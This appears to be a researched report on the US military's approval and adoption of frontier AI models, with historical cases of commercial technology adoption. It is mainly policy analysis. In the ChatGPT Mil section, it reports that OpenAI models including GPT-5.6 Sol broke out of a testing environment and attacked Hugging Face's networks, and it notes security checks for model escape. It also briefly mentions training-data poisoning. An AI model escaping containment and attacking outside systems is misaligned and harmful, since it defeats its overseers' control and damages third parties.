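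The time saving is plausible because the team no longer waits in a queue for every update. The manager of Operation StormBreaker, a Marine Corps platform that works on similar principles, told FedTech that it delivers mission-ready software orders of magnitude faster than before, and FedTech reports that delivering authorized software there takes minutes. These claims come from people who built or promote such platforms, and they usually count only the time after the platform itself has been approved. A continuous ATO doesn't make the first approval any easier, but Carroll accepts that the dramatic results are real for programs that have already invested in the tools and won an official's trust.

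A continuous authorization to operate (ATO) is harder to apply to a rented frontier model than to a team's own code. The team can test the software around the model at every release, but it didn't build the model, and a code scanner won't show how a new version behaves. A continuous ATO could cover new models if the authorizing official and the team agreed in advance on tests for them. Otherwise, they will probably have to decide whether each new model counts as a major change.

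Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement for all systems since 2014, but Carroll says that programs rarely achieve it. In September 2025 the Department of War tried again with the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which succeeds its version of the Risk Management Framework. The construct has five phases, beginning with design, and ten tenets, including automation, inheritance and reciprocity. The department promised that it would replace snapshot assessments with continuous ones. Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far, but in August 2026 she thought it was too recent to judge. She expects it to help most with software that already fits the military's approved clouds, and sees little benefit for new companies trying to find an authorizing official.

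### Automating the checks and the paperwork

In April 2025, Arrington announced another shortcut, the Software Fast Track, which is separate from the Air Force's Fast Track ATO. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would use AI tools to radically shorten a process that takes months or years. The announcement was a statement of intent, so it can't be used on its own to estimate how much time the program saves.

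The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026, lets companies upload their code to an Army platform before bidding for a contract. Automated tools check the code, and the company learns almost immediately what it must fix. An Army software architect said the idea is "not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process more accessible (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

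Code that passes moves into an IL5 environment. Chiulli has described the result as a "first initial vetting," so it probably doesn't replace an authorizing official's decision about a particular mission. For now, a company needs a Defense Department access card to log in, which excludes many of the newcomers that Gatekeeper is meant to help. The Army plans to open Gatekeeper more widely and, in the following quarter, to add frontier models to the checks, starting with OpenAI's.

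The CDAO is piloting AI agents that write compliance documents. Stanley said generative AI could do much of the work that now has people typing "massive pages of documents every time," but he has not given any results. The idea is sensible because documents caused much of the delay described in the Naval Postgraduate School study, and current models can fill in forms. One practitioner told Carroll that AI was already using project records to show how a system meets each control.

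But much of the delay comes before there are any forms for an agent to complete. Carroll concludes that a new company spends a disproportionate share of the time finding an authorizing official, learning what that official wants and settling the system's category and controls. At least one program faced an official with a backlog of more than a year. Her breakdown is rough and based on practitioners' experiences. If she is right, faster paperwork could just send more packages to the same few officials. Assessors might also approve AI-written documents without understanding them, which Carroll thinks already happens with documents written by people.

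Congress has tried to make officials answer for delays. The defense law for fiscal 2026 requires "mandatory timelines" for authorizing officials' work on cloud-hosted services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Carroll adds that officials must justify delays in writing, that programs can appeal, and that the department must report to Congress twice a year. The House's version left the time limit to the department's chief information officer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed*. These reports to Congress could eventually supply the figures that Carroll couldn't find.

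In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a measure specifically for AI. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes it as a framework, under the CDAO, for rapidly authorizing and deploying AI systems on the department's shared AI platforms. The framework would help most where the department already has an approved platform for the model.

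### A new vendor and a new version

Two hypothetical models come out on the same day, both for unclassified work at IL5. The first belongs to a small company with its own data center and no military customers. The second is the latest version of a model that staff already use through an approved cloud. The times below are invented, though the first model's total falls within the Naval Postgraduate School study's range.

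The small company spends two months finding an office that wants its product and an authorizing official with time to consider it. Getting into the official's portal and learning the requirements takes two more months. The system needs 400 controls, and the company must provide all of them itself because it owns the data center. It spends five months building and documenting them and getting DISA's provisional authorization for its cloud. Assessment takes a month, and the company then waits four months for a decision on its package. It gets its ATO after 14 months, if nobody sends the package back.

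Suppose the service also needs 400 controls for the second model and inherits 80 percent of them from its cloud. The program already documented the remaining 80 for the previous version. Its engineers describe what has changed, rerun their security tests and send the results to the authorizing official's staff, who decide that the update is routine. Users have the new model in three weeks.

Suppose instead that the staff decide a new model is a major change. The program spends a month reassessing the controls the model affects, and then the package joins the same four-month queue as every other package. The delay is five months, although the model, the cloud and the security evidence are the same as before.

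Hegseth's target of 30 days from public release is realistic for a new version of a model in an approved service, if officials treat the update as routine. A small company has no hope of meeting it, however good its model. The process favors established suppliers, so a laboratory without its own approved cloud has a strong reason to sell through a company that has one.

### What an ATO does not test

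An ATO covers security, which the framework defines as keeping information confidential, protecting it from tampering and keeping it available. A model could meet every security control and still invent a fuel figure, misread a map or give worse advice than the previous version.

The ATO process considers the mission mainly to judge how much harm a security failure would do. Porchia and Finkenstadt say that control measures for model accuracy, and ways to handle models that keep changing, still have to be developed. An ATO is therefore not evidence that a model is accurate or fit for a task, and other people have to test for that.

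Some security failures may show up only as poor performance. For example, an enemy could poison a model's training data so that the model gives bad advice about one kind of target. An assessor who checks access rules and scan results could easily miss this.

### When the wait is itself a risk

Slow approval can leave a military with less secure or less reliable software, although the usual argument about ATOs sets speed against security. Carroll cites a former intelligence officer who told a podcast that he believed software was the reason a number of civilians had died. He said fixes for known operational problems were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process." Carroll doesn't identify the incident, so readers can't tell from her account whether the fixes would have saved anyone. A delayed fix could plausibly lead to deaths, and the process gives an authorizing official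 no particular reason to consider that risk.

An Amazon employee told Carroll that the company builds the same cloud services for commercial, Secret and Top Secret customers, but that long approvals can keep more secure designs out of the classified versions. The customers with the most sensitive data may therefore wait longest for better protection.

In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board proposed dropping security approval before deployment and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this because a fine can't recover secrets that a system has already leaked. She would keep the first approval, publish the small set of controls that matter most, and let a system that meets them spread across the services automatically. AI agents acting as "red teams" would then attack it continuously to find its weaknesses. Nuclear command systems and a few others would be exempt.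 AI is now good enough at finding software flaws to make this testing plausible, but programs would have to budget for it, and officials would have to give up their right to refuse a system that a colleague had approved.

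## How long did armed forces take to adopt earlier commercial computing?

Frontier models have been widely available only since late 2022, so hardly any armed force has had time to take one through all eight stages, from release to rewritten manuals. Older commercial technology has a longer record. Since the 1990s the US government has put commercial processors into submarines, rented computing capacity from Amazon for its intelligence agencies, fought Palantir in court over intelligence software and run image recognition on drone video. It also kept floppy disks in a nuclear command system until 2019. The quickest of these projects reached its first user within months, and the slowest change took nearly two decades.

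### Permission to buy what everyone else buys

The Pentagon used to write its own specifications for many of the things it bought. According to Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), officials were trying to eliminate more than 30,000 of these specifications, including the kind that led to 700-page contracts for chocolate-chip cookies.

On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry reversed the Department of Defense's preference for military specifications over civilian standards. In a memorandum, *Specifications & Standards* (1994), he told program offices to describe the performance they needed and leave the design to suppliers. If that wasn't practicable, they had to use a civilian standard. They could use a military specification only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver." Perry wanted access to commercial technology, which in computing was improving far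 faster than anything the military could develop itself.

The policy took effect at once, but its results have no clear date. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) said the department had been trying for more than 20 years to rely less on military specifications, with only modest success. Perry wrote that the problem of unique military systems "does not begin with the standards" but with the requirements. If an office asks for something that no company sells, it won't get a commercial product under any standard.

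The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which Congress passed the same year, requires agencies to find out whether a commercial product would meet their needs before they ask for bids, perhaps after reasonable changes to the product or the requirement. An Army office was still violating the law twenty-one years later.

### New computers for old sonar

In the mid-1990s, foreign submarines were becoming so quiet that the US Navy was losing its ability to track them. The traditional response would have been a program costing billions of dollars over 12 or more years, according to *The A-RCI Process* (Johnson, 2004). The Navy had neither the money nor the time, so it kept its submarines' existing underwater microphones and replaced the computers that processed their signals with commercial ones. The program was called Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI.

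The Navy first tried to do this through its existing sonar upgrade programs and failed (Thapa, 2013, *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion (ARCI) Program Case Study*). In 1995 the Naval Sea Systems Command pooled the money from all those programs, and A-RCI began in November 1997. The first version relied partly on custom circuit cards, which often failed, and partly on commercial cards so specialized that their makers gave a small customer like the Navy little help. The engineers switched to more common parts, and reliability improved.

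The important technical decision was to put a layer of software, called middleware, between the sonar programs and the processors. Programmers wrote for the middleware, so the Navy could change the processors without rewriting the sonar programs. It could then release new software every year and new hardware every two years, on separate schedules. No submarine got every update. Boudreau (2006) reports in *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* that a single boat usually got new software every two years and new processors every four.

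Johnson reports that work on one software build began in January 1999, laboratory evaluation ended in July, and a sea test followed in November. Engineers then installed the software on the submarine USS Memphis, which left on an operational mission in the summer of 2000. The build contained more than a million lines of code and took about 18 months to go from the start of work to that mission. The Navy also adopted new hardware quickly. The first submarines in each cycle could go to sea with processors that the Navy had bought only six months after they reached the commercial market.

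The Navy also took the choice of software away from its main contractor and let small companies, universities and government laboratories compete. Reviewers ran each candidate program on recordings of real submarines, so they could compare it directly with the other candidates and with the version already at sea.

Most accounts of A-RCI come from people with a stake in it. Johnson was its deputy program manager, and Lockheed Martin, which assembled and installed the upgrades, sponsored Thapa's study. Johnson credits the program with a sevenfold improvement in the performance of towed arrays, the strings of microphones that submarines pull behind them. The National Research Council, which had less reason to favor the program, also judged it favorably in *An Assessment of Undersea Weapons Science and Technology* (2000).

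The Pentagon's independent weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), was much less impressed. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System* (2003) found that the Navy had deployed submarines with the second phase of the system without completing its operational tests. For the third phase, testers needed six attempts to finish a ten-day test plan. After tests in 2008, DOT&E agreed that A-RCI was better than the old sonar but had too little data to conclude that the yearly upgrades improved what submarines could do.

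By 2022 A-RCI was on every Navy submarine, but DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* (2022) reported that the Navy had still not finished testing software it began installing in August 2019 and November 2020. The Navy often couldn't spare a submarine for the tests. So A-RCI was fast partly because the Navy let testing fall behind deployment. That may have been reasonable, since the old sonar was worse, but the 18 months don't include all the testing the rules required.

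### One cloud in court for months, another for years

Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet in 2006. The CIA asked for bids for its own cloud in 2012 and chose Amazon in early 2013, for a contract worth up to $600 million. IBM protested, and GAO agreed with part of its complaint (Greene, 2013, *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract*). The dispute held up the contract until October 2013. The cloud was running less than ten months later (Nextgov, 2014, *CIA's Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live*). It took about 18 months to go from award to operation, including a delay of roughly eight months from IBM's challenge.

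Amazon built this cloud on private premises for all 17 intelligence agencies. Each agency had a say in the security accreditation, so all of them had vouched for the cloud by the time it launched. The design thus included the reciprocity that military offices find so hard to achieve. Moving the agencies' work onto the cloud took longer. In June 2015, a National Security Agency official was still describing how it helped agencies "stuck in heritage systems" to start moving, according to Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015).

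The Defense Department fared much worse. It launched the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) in 2017, asked for bids in July 2018 and awarded the single-company contract, worth up to $10 billion, to Microsoft in October 2019. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* reports that Amazon claimed President Trump's hostility to its chief executive had influenced the award, while Oracle claimed Amazon had influenced the requirements. Facing more litigation, the department cancelled JEDI in July 2021, before anyone had used it.

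Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Officials took 17 months to reach the award in December 2022, according to Lopez (2022), *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*. Work on the first orders began in March 2023, according to Defense Daily's *DISA Awards Initial Task Orders Under $9 Billion Enterprise Cloud Program*. By 2025 the department had placed $2.7 billion of orders, about half of them for unclassified work, according to the official responsible, quoted in MeriTalk (2025). Orders take an average of 45 business days from request to award, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

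The delay to JEDI makes the military look slower to adopt cloud computing than it was, because offices that needed a cloud could often use another one. The Air Force had its own, Cloud One, and the Pentagon's AI center began using it in 2020 while JEDI was in court. The department still lacked a common way to buy commercial cloud at the unclassified, Secret and Top Secret levels. The CIA had also picked a single winner and faced a challenge from a losing bidder, but JEDI was more than 16 times as large, so its losing bidders had much more reason to keep fighting.

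### The Army and Palantir

Palantir began selling its data platform, Gotham, in 2009. The software combines information from different databases so that analysts can search and display it in one place. The Army was spending billions on its own system for a similar purpose, the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), and soldiers in the field complained that it was too complicated.

Some units got Palantir's software through an urgent request, to map roadside bombs and track the intelligence about them. When more units asked for it, the Army blocked their orders, according to Defense News' *Palantir who successfully sued the Army just won a major Army contract* (2019). By 2013, a congressman wanted the Army to cancel DCGS-A and buy Palantir's software instead.

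The appeals court's opinion in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2018) describes in unusual detail what the Army did next. In July 2014, a study the Army had commissioned for the next version of DCGS-A recommended starting with a commercial data platform and a commercial cloud, then adding applications. An Army analysis in July 2015 also favored combining commercial products with new development. That same month, a third Army document concluded that the project "cannot be procured as a commercial product." It named three features the market didn't offer but gave no analysis to support its broader claim. In December, the Army asked for bids from companies that would design, develop and integrate the whole system.

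Palantir protested to GAO, lost, and sued in June 2016. The government issued its formal justification for rejecting commercial products the day after Palantir sued. That autumn, the trial court ruled that the Army had broken the 1994 law by failing to determine whether commercial products could meet its needs, and the appeals court agreed in September 2018. Neither court had to decide whether Gotham was the better system.

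By the time of the appeal ruling, the Army had changed its approach. In March 2018 it chose Palantir and Raytheon to compete with finished products, and soldiers tried both for a year. It wanted software that ran on an ordinary laptop and took no more than eight hours to learn. In March 2019 Palantir won the first order, worth $20 million, under a contract with a ceiling of $876 million. The Los Angeles Times (2019) cited industry experts who said this was the first time a Silicon Valley software company had led a defense program of record.

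By then, Gotham had been on sale for ten years and soldiers had been using it for at least six. In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) announced that it was combining 75 contracts into a single agreement with Palantir, which is a reasonable, if somewhat arbitrary, marker of widespread use.

### Project Maven

On 26 April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed a memo creating a small team, soon known as Project Maven, to bring commercial image recognition into the military. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to pick out objects such as vehicles and people. The team's first task was to support the campaign against the Islamic State.

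Neural networks improved sharply at image recognition in 2012, and by the end of 2015 developers could download good free tools for building them. Maven's first algorithms were in use in the Middle East in December 2017, about eight months after the memo. Of the eight stages, Maven reached live operations long before routine use.

Progress was slower and messier after that. Google supplied some of the technology, but after thousands of its employees protested, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Palantir and other companies took over, and a tool for labeling video grew into the Maven Smart System. From 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the software in repeated exercises, where soldiers could tell the developers what was wrong with it.

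The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images for the military, took over much of the project and made its part a program of record in November 2023. Maven was in use in a war after eight months, but it took more than six and a half years to get a permanent place in the budget. Language models came later, after Palantir and Anthropic became partners in November 2024.

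### Floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System carries messages to American nuclear forces. In 2016 GAO found that it still ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks, a format that most offices had abandoned by the mid-1980s. The Defense Department planned to replace the storage by the end of fiscal 2017, but the Air Force didn't get rid of the disks until June 2019, nearly 19 years after USB flash drives first went on sale.

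Each year the machines stayed in service, spare parts and people who understood the equipment became harder to find. But the reasons for keeping them also applied every year. The machines worked, a mistake during replacement could interrupt nuclear command, and they had no internet connection for hackers to exploit.

### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

| Technology | On sale | First use | Widespread or permanent use | Main influences on the pace |
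|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial processors for sonar | New models throughout | From November 1997; later processors bought six months after release | Every submarine by 2022 at the latest | Middleware, pooled money, late testing |
| Cloud for intelligence agencies | 2006 | About August 2014 | Agencies still moving in during 2015 | One buyer and a shared approval, after months in court |
| Cloud across the Defense Department | 2006 | March 2023 under JWCC, earlier on separate clouds | $2.7 billion of orders by 2025 | Lawsuits over one very large contract |
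| Palantir's Gotham in the Army | 2009 | By 2013, in some field units | Program of record in March 2019 | Wartime requests, then Army resistance, then a lawsuit |
| Image recognition in Project Maven | About 2015 | December 2017 | Program of record in November 2023 | Wartime demand, then changes of supplier and owner |
| Modern storage for nuclear command | 2000 | June 2019 | June 2019 | Old equipment that still worked |

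War gets technology to its first users quickly. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had Palantir's software years before the Army wanted it, and Maven went from a memo to a combat zone in eight months. But an urgent request covers particular units and a particular need and doesn't create a budget line. Both products took years more to become programs of record. The submariners couldn't cite a war, but they had recordings that showed how far they had fallen behind.

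Middleware is probably the easiest of A-RCI's advantages to copy. It let the Navy replace one part of the sonar without disturbing the rest, so each change was small. The Army took the opposite approach with DCGS-A, arguing that the tasks were so closely related that only one company could do them. That left no obvious place for a commercial product. The 2014 study had proposed a method closer to the Navy's.

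Money mattered most when someone controlled a steady supply of it. Boudreau found that A-RCI needed continuous funding for research, purchases and operations at the same time, which a normal weapon budget doesn't provide. A-RCI started only after the Navy had pooled its upgrade money under one command. However, JEDI produced nothing even though it had an owner and could have received up to $10 billion.

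Lawsuits and bid disputes delayed some purchases, but one lawsuit ended a delay. IBM held up the CIA by months, and the fight over JEDI held up the Defense Department by years. Palantir, however, had an order less than three years after it sued, for a product the Army had refused for years to buy widely. The Pentagon seems to have learned from JEDI to avoid contracts with a single winner. It spread its 2025 AI agreements over four companies and its 2026 classified agreements over eight, so losing bidders have less reason to sue.

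### How well does the comparison fit?

Language models have some large advantages over all these precedents. The department already has commercial clouds at three levels of classification, and a model can inherit much of its security approval from them, so the department doesn't have to repeat the years of delay over JEDI. Staff can start using a chatbot with almost no training, and many have used one at home, whereas the Army had to insist on intelligence software that soldiers could learn in a day. One model can do many kinds of work, so an office doesn't need a new requirement for each job.

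The rented model also seems to come with its own version of middleware. Its input and output are both text, so engineers can often replace one model with another by changing a few settings. But a new language model gives different answers even when everything around it still connects properly, whereas the Navy's sonar program did the same calculations sooner when it moved to a faster processor.

Frontier models are also harder to test than sonar software. Sonar reviewers could play the same recording to two programs and see which one found the submarine. An office can give two models the same set of questions, but it has no comparable way to determine which of two draft operations plans is better. Even with its recordings, the Navy couldn't finish operational tests on software that arrived once a year and later once every two years. Frontier models arrive far more often. A military that insists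 on fully testing each one will always be behind, but skipping full tests will mean using incompletely tested software, as the Navy did, when the product is less predictable.

The Navy owned its submarines' processors and could keep using them for as long as they worked. Armed forces that rent a language model also depend on the laboratory, which can retire the model or object to how they use it. Google's departure from Maven was an early example of this problem, and Anthropic's dispute with the department was a much bigger one. The precedents suggest that language models should reach military desktops sooner than earlier technology did, but they give much less reason to expect a shorter wait for routine use or changed doctrine, where testing, money and habit caused the delays.

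Six cases are too few to give a reliable average, and these six, all American, are not a representative sample. Researchers wrote about A-RCI because it was a success, and Boudreau wondered whether it had depended on an unusual group of leaders. Palantir's case is well documented because a court made the Army produce its files, and JEDI's because it involved billions of dollars and a president. Researchers rarely write case studies about an office that buys spreadsheets and starts using them a month later, or about a useful product that never finds a military buyer. Leaving out the quick purchases makes armed forces look slower than they are, and leaving out the products they never bought makes them look faster.

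The starting dates are also partly a matter of choice, so any single historical figure for military delay depends on several judgments like this one. The CIA's cloud became available 18 months after the contract award and eight years after Amazon launched its first cloud services in 2006, though few large companies would have trusted a public cloud with their secrets in 2006 either. Maven was first used eight months after the memo and about two years after the first good free tools appeared.

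## How long have frontier models taken to reach US military networks?

Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its Secret and Top Secret clouds 35 days after the public release, the shortest delay for a frontier model. When ChatGPT appeared on GenAI.mil, the model behind it was about six months old. For comparison, the US Navy could send a submarine to sea with processors that had been on sale for only six months.

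The table lists the main cases for which companies or officials have published usable dates. Azure Government is Microsoft's unclassified cloud for public bodies, and GovCloud is the equivalent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Some arrival dates are announcement dates, so the models may have arrived a little earlier.

| Model | Public release | Where it arrived | Date | What happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
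| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | 7 May 2024 | Installed for testing | 420 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Azure Government, IL5 | 3 September 2024 | Service approved | 113 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | 16 January 2025 | Service authorized | 248 days |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Microsoft's Secret cloud, IL6 | Early February 2025 | Service authorized | About 270 days |
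| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | Palantir's IL6 environment | Early November 2024 | Available in Palantir's software | About 245 days |
| Claude 3.5 | 20 June 2024 | Palantir's IL6 environment | Early November 2024 | Available in Palantir's software | About 135 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds | 15 January 2026 | Available | 35 days |
| GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 3 June 2026 | Available | About 90 days |
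| GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | GenAI.mil, IL5 | 31 August 2026 | Staff could log on | About 180 days |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 24 August 2026 | Available | 46 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government | 9 September 2026 | Available | 62 days |

Most of the lags are measured to the date of an authorization, or of availability in a cloud where military offices can build their own tools. Only the GenAI.mil row gives the day when ordinary staff across the department could log on and use a model.

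Most of the models in the table are OpenAI's because Microsoft and Amazon publish dates for them. Gemini has been on GenAI.mil since the portal opened on 9 December 2025, and Grok arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. Vincent gives their product names, Gemini for Government and Grok for Government, but no version numbers, so we can't tell which release date to count from. AWS (2026) added Grok 4.6 to GovCloud on 28 August, three days before Grok reached the portal, though the portal may run a different version.

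The table also leaves out models that the government skipped. Microsoft's undated list of OpenAI models in Azure Government includes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 but not GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A skipped model has no lag to measure, so an average of the rows would make the government look more up to date than it was. OpenAI has released models since GPT-5.6, but neither cloud company appears to have announced one for military networks.

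### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 on classified clouds

Microsoft's first classified installation went live in May 2024 after about 18 months of work. That work must have started around November 2022, some four months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public. The job therefore took longer than the 420 days between release and installation, and that lag would have been longer if Microsoft had waited for the release before starting.

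DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* reports that GPT-4 was at first installed only for testing. Accreditation for real Top Secret work came on 16 January 2025, 674 days after GPT-4's release, and by then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 as its main model. The accreditation covered 26 Microsoft products, and Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) gave GPT-4o as an example of the models agencies could now use.

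The three approvals listed for GPT-4o were for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models. Once officials had approved the service at each level, Microsoft could add later models without seeking approval for the whole service again. This probably explains most of the fall from 248 days for GPT-4o to 35 for GPT-5.2 on the Top Secret cloud. Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) also reports that government customers' requests for faster access "influenced an accelerated release timeline." If so, 35 days may be how long Microsoft takes when it prioritizes a model, and other models may take longer.

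Microsoft offered GPT-5.2 to its commercial customers on the day OpenAI announced it, and to its customers on classified networks 35 days later.

In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude had become accessible in Palantir's AI platform earlier that month. The platform's environment already had IL6 accreditation, and the Amazon tool Palantir used to deploy Claude was also accredited. Claude 3.5 was still more than four months old by then. Even with an accredited host, the companies may have needed that time to agree on terms and fit the model into Palantir's software.

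A lower classification doesn't guarantee a shorter wait either. GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach the unclassified Azure Government, according to Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), almost twice as long as GPT-5.2 took to cross the air gap. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-5.6 may have needed more computing capacity. But the air gap doesn't have to add months to every update once an installation exists behind it.

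### ChatGPT's 203 days

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would deploy a custom version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* also announced the plan but gave no delivery date. Some press coverage treated the deployment as if it had already happened. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* referred to the "recent addition" of ChatGPT and said the portal had already added Grok as well, but staff could not use either for another six months.

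In June an OpenAI official said ChatGPT would arrive on GenAI.mil in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It went live on 31 August, 203 days after the original announcement and around eight weeks after the promised date. Grok was also late. Officials had promised it for "early 2026," according to a news item on a Department of War website.

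The 203 days run from the department's announcement of the product to its delivery. The model's own lag was shorter, because the model that staff eventually got had not yet been released on 9 February. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that the portal was offering "5.4 Terra" and would soon move to GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI uses the name Terra for a member of the 5.6 family, so "5.4 Terra" was presumably ordinary GPT-5.4. OpenAI released that model in early March, which gives a lag of about 180 days.

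GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days by the time ChatGPT opened on the portal, so its users started one version behind.

The launch product, ChatGPT Mil, needed a separate environment because the department can't put controlled unclassified information into a commercial model. Work on it began in February, according to Tucker. A former defense official who had taken part in similar tests called the preparation "arduous." Engineers have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get into it or the model could get out of it.

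The second of those worries became more plausible in July 2026, when, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, a group of OpenAI models that included GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident makes months of security testing easier to defend, at least for a system meant to serve more than three million people. But it doesn't explain the delay from early July, for which Tucker gives no specific reason.

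### Why OpenAI's models took both 35 days and six months

Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to a service that already had authorizations, computers and customers, whereas OpenAI and the department were putting a complete application, ChatGPT Mil, on a new portal. ChatGPT Mil came with stored files, long-running projects and "custom GPTs," which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular task. Each of these features raises security questions that a model alone doesn't, such as who can open a colleague's files.

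The two figures also have different endpoints. Microsoft's 35 days ended when military and intelligence offices could start building tools with GPT-5.2, while ChatGPT Mil's six months ended when anyone with access to the portal could type in a question. The lag for GPT-5.2 would have been more than 35 days, perhaps much more, if it were counted from release until ordinary staff had a working chat window.

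GPT-5.4 took 90 days to reach GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government customers, and all but two days of that lag passed before Amazon sold the model to anyone. AWS dates the model's launch on Bedrock, its commercial service for renting AI models, to 1 June 2026. AWS (2026) announced it in GovCloud two days later. Amazon's late start was probably due to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had limited sales through rival clouds.

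Approval for military data followed within weeks. An AWS newsletter for the second half of June listed GPT-5.4 among the models that had received IL4 and IL5 approval in GovCloud. GPT-5.4 was therefore cleared for controlled unclassified information in AWS's cloud at least two months before it appeared on GenAI.mil at the same level. Most of the remaining delay must have come from the portal, the application and their security checks.

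The same batch of approvals included OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, about ten months after their weights became public in August 2025. Freely available weights evidently don't lead to quick approval if no customer is pressing for it.

A fairer comparison for ChatGPT Mil is the GPT-4 installation of 2024, which was also the first of its kind. Microsoft worked on that installation for about 18 months before it went live, and accreditation took another eight months. ChatGPT Mil launched less than seven months after work began, which seems quick by comparison. If the earlier pattern holds, updates to ChatGPT Mil should be much faster than its launch. The time GPT-5.6 Terra takes to replace GPT-5.4 there will be the first evidence.

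### Has the department met its 30-day target?

No published case on military networks meets the target in Hegseth's memorandum. GPT-5.2 reached the Secret and Top Secret clouds five days too late to meet it. The memorandum contributed little to that speed, because Hegseth signed it on 9 January, six days before Microsoft's announcement.

The later results are worse. GPT-5.4 took about 90 days to reach GovCloud and about 180 to reach GenAI.mil. Two of the three GPT-5.6 models reached GovCloud in 46 days, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), but GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach Azure Government. It had already missed the deadline on GenAI.mil when ChatGPT Mil opened. On its first day, ChatGPT Mil also failed the Department of War memorandum's looser test, that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old."

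OpenAI got GPT-5.6 to federal customers in one day, through a version of ChatGPT approved at the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the civilian approval program. Nextgov/FCW reports that this level covers controlled unclassified information for civilian agencies, but the Defense Department requires IL4 or IL5 for the same kind of material. The one-day release therefore shows that OpenAI can quickly deliver a model to a government service it already runs, but not that the military can deliver one to its own networks as quickly.

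These results all concern OpenAI. Google and xAI may have met the target with some version of Gemini or Grok, but we can't check without the version numbers. The target has meant little for Anthropic since early 2026, when the department designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. Michael didn't say which "newer versions" of ChatGPT the Maven users had in September, so Maven could be ahead of GenAI.mil or just as far behind. The CDAO has to report deployment speed to the deputy secretary every month, so the department probably has the figures it would need to answer these questions.

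The department could reasonably defend ChatGPT Mil's timeline by arguing that a 30-day target makes sense only for updates to a system that is already running, and that 2026 was mostly a year of first installations. That argument doesn't work for GPT-5.6 on Azure Government, where OpenAI's models had been available for two years.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 could both speed up and slow down adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it directs national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly, from several vendors, and to build high-security computing facilities for future ones. More computing capacity would remove one of the obstacles that Tucker's source described. But agencies must also ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on, presumably in response to the dispute with Anthropic.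 Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 modifies a system, and if an official has to approve each replacement, the approval could take up much of the 30 days. A standing approval for updates that pass agreed tests would avoid this delay.

### Why "available" overstates access

After DISA approved Azure OpenAI at IL4 and IL5, each military office still needed its own authority to operate, and then money, an account and an environment to run the model in, before its soldiers or civilians could use the service. Wes Anderson, a Microsoft vice president posting as wesand (2024), wrote in *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5* that the approval "gives components the ability to authorize use of the service."

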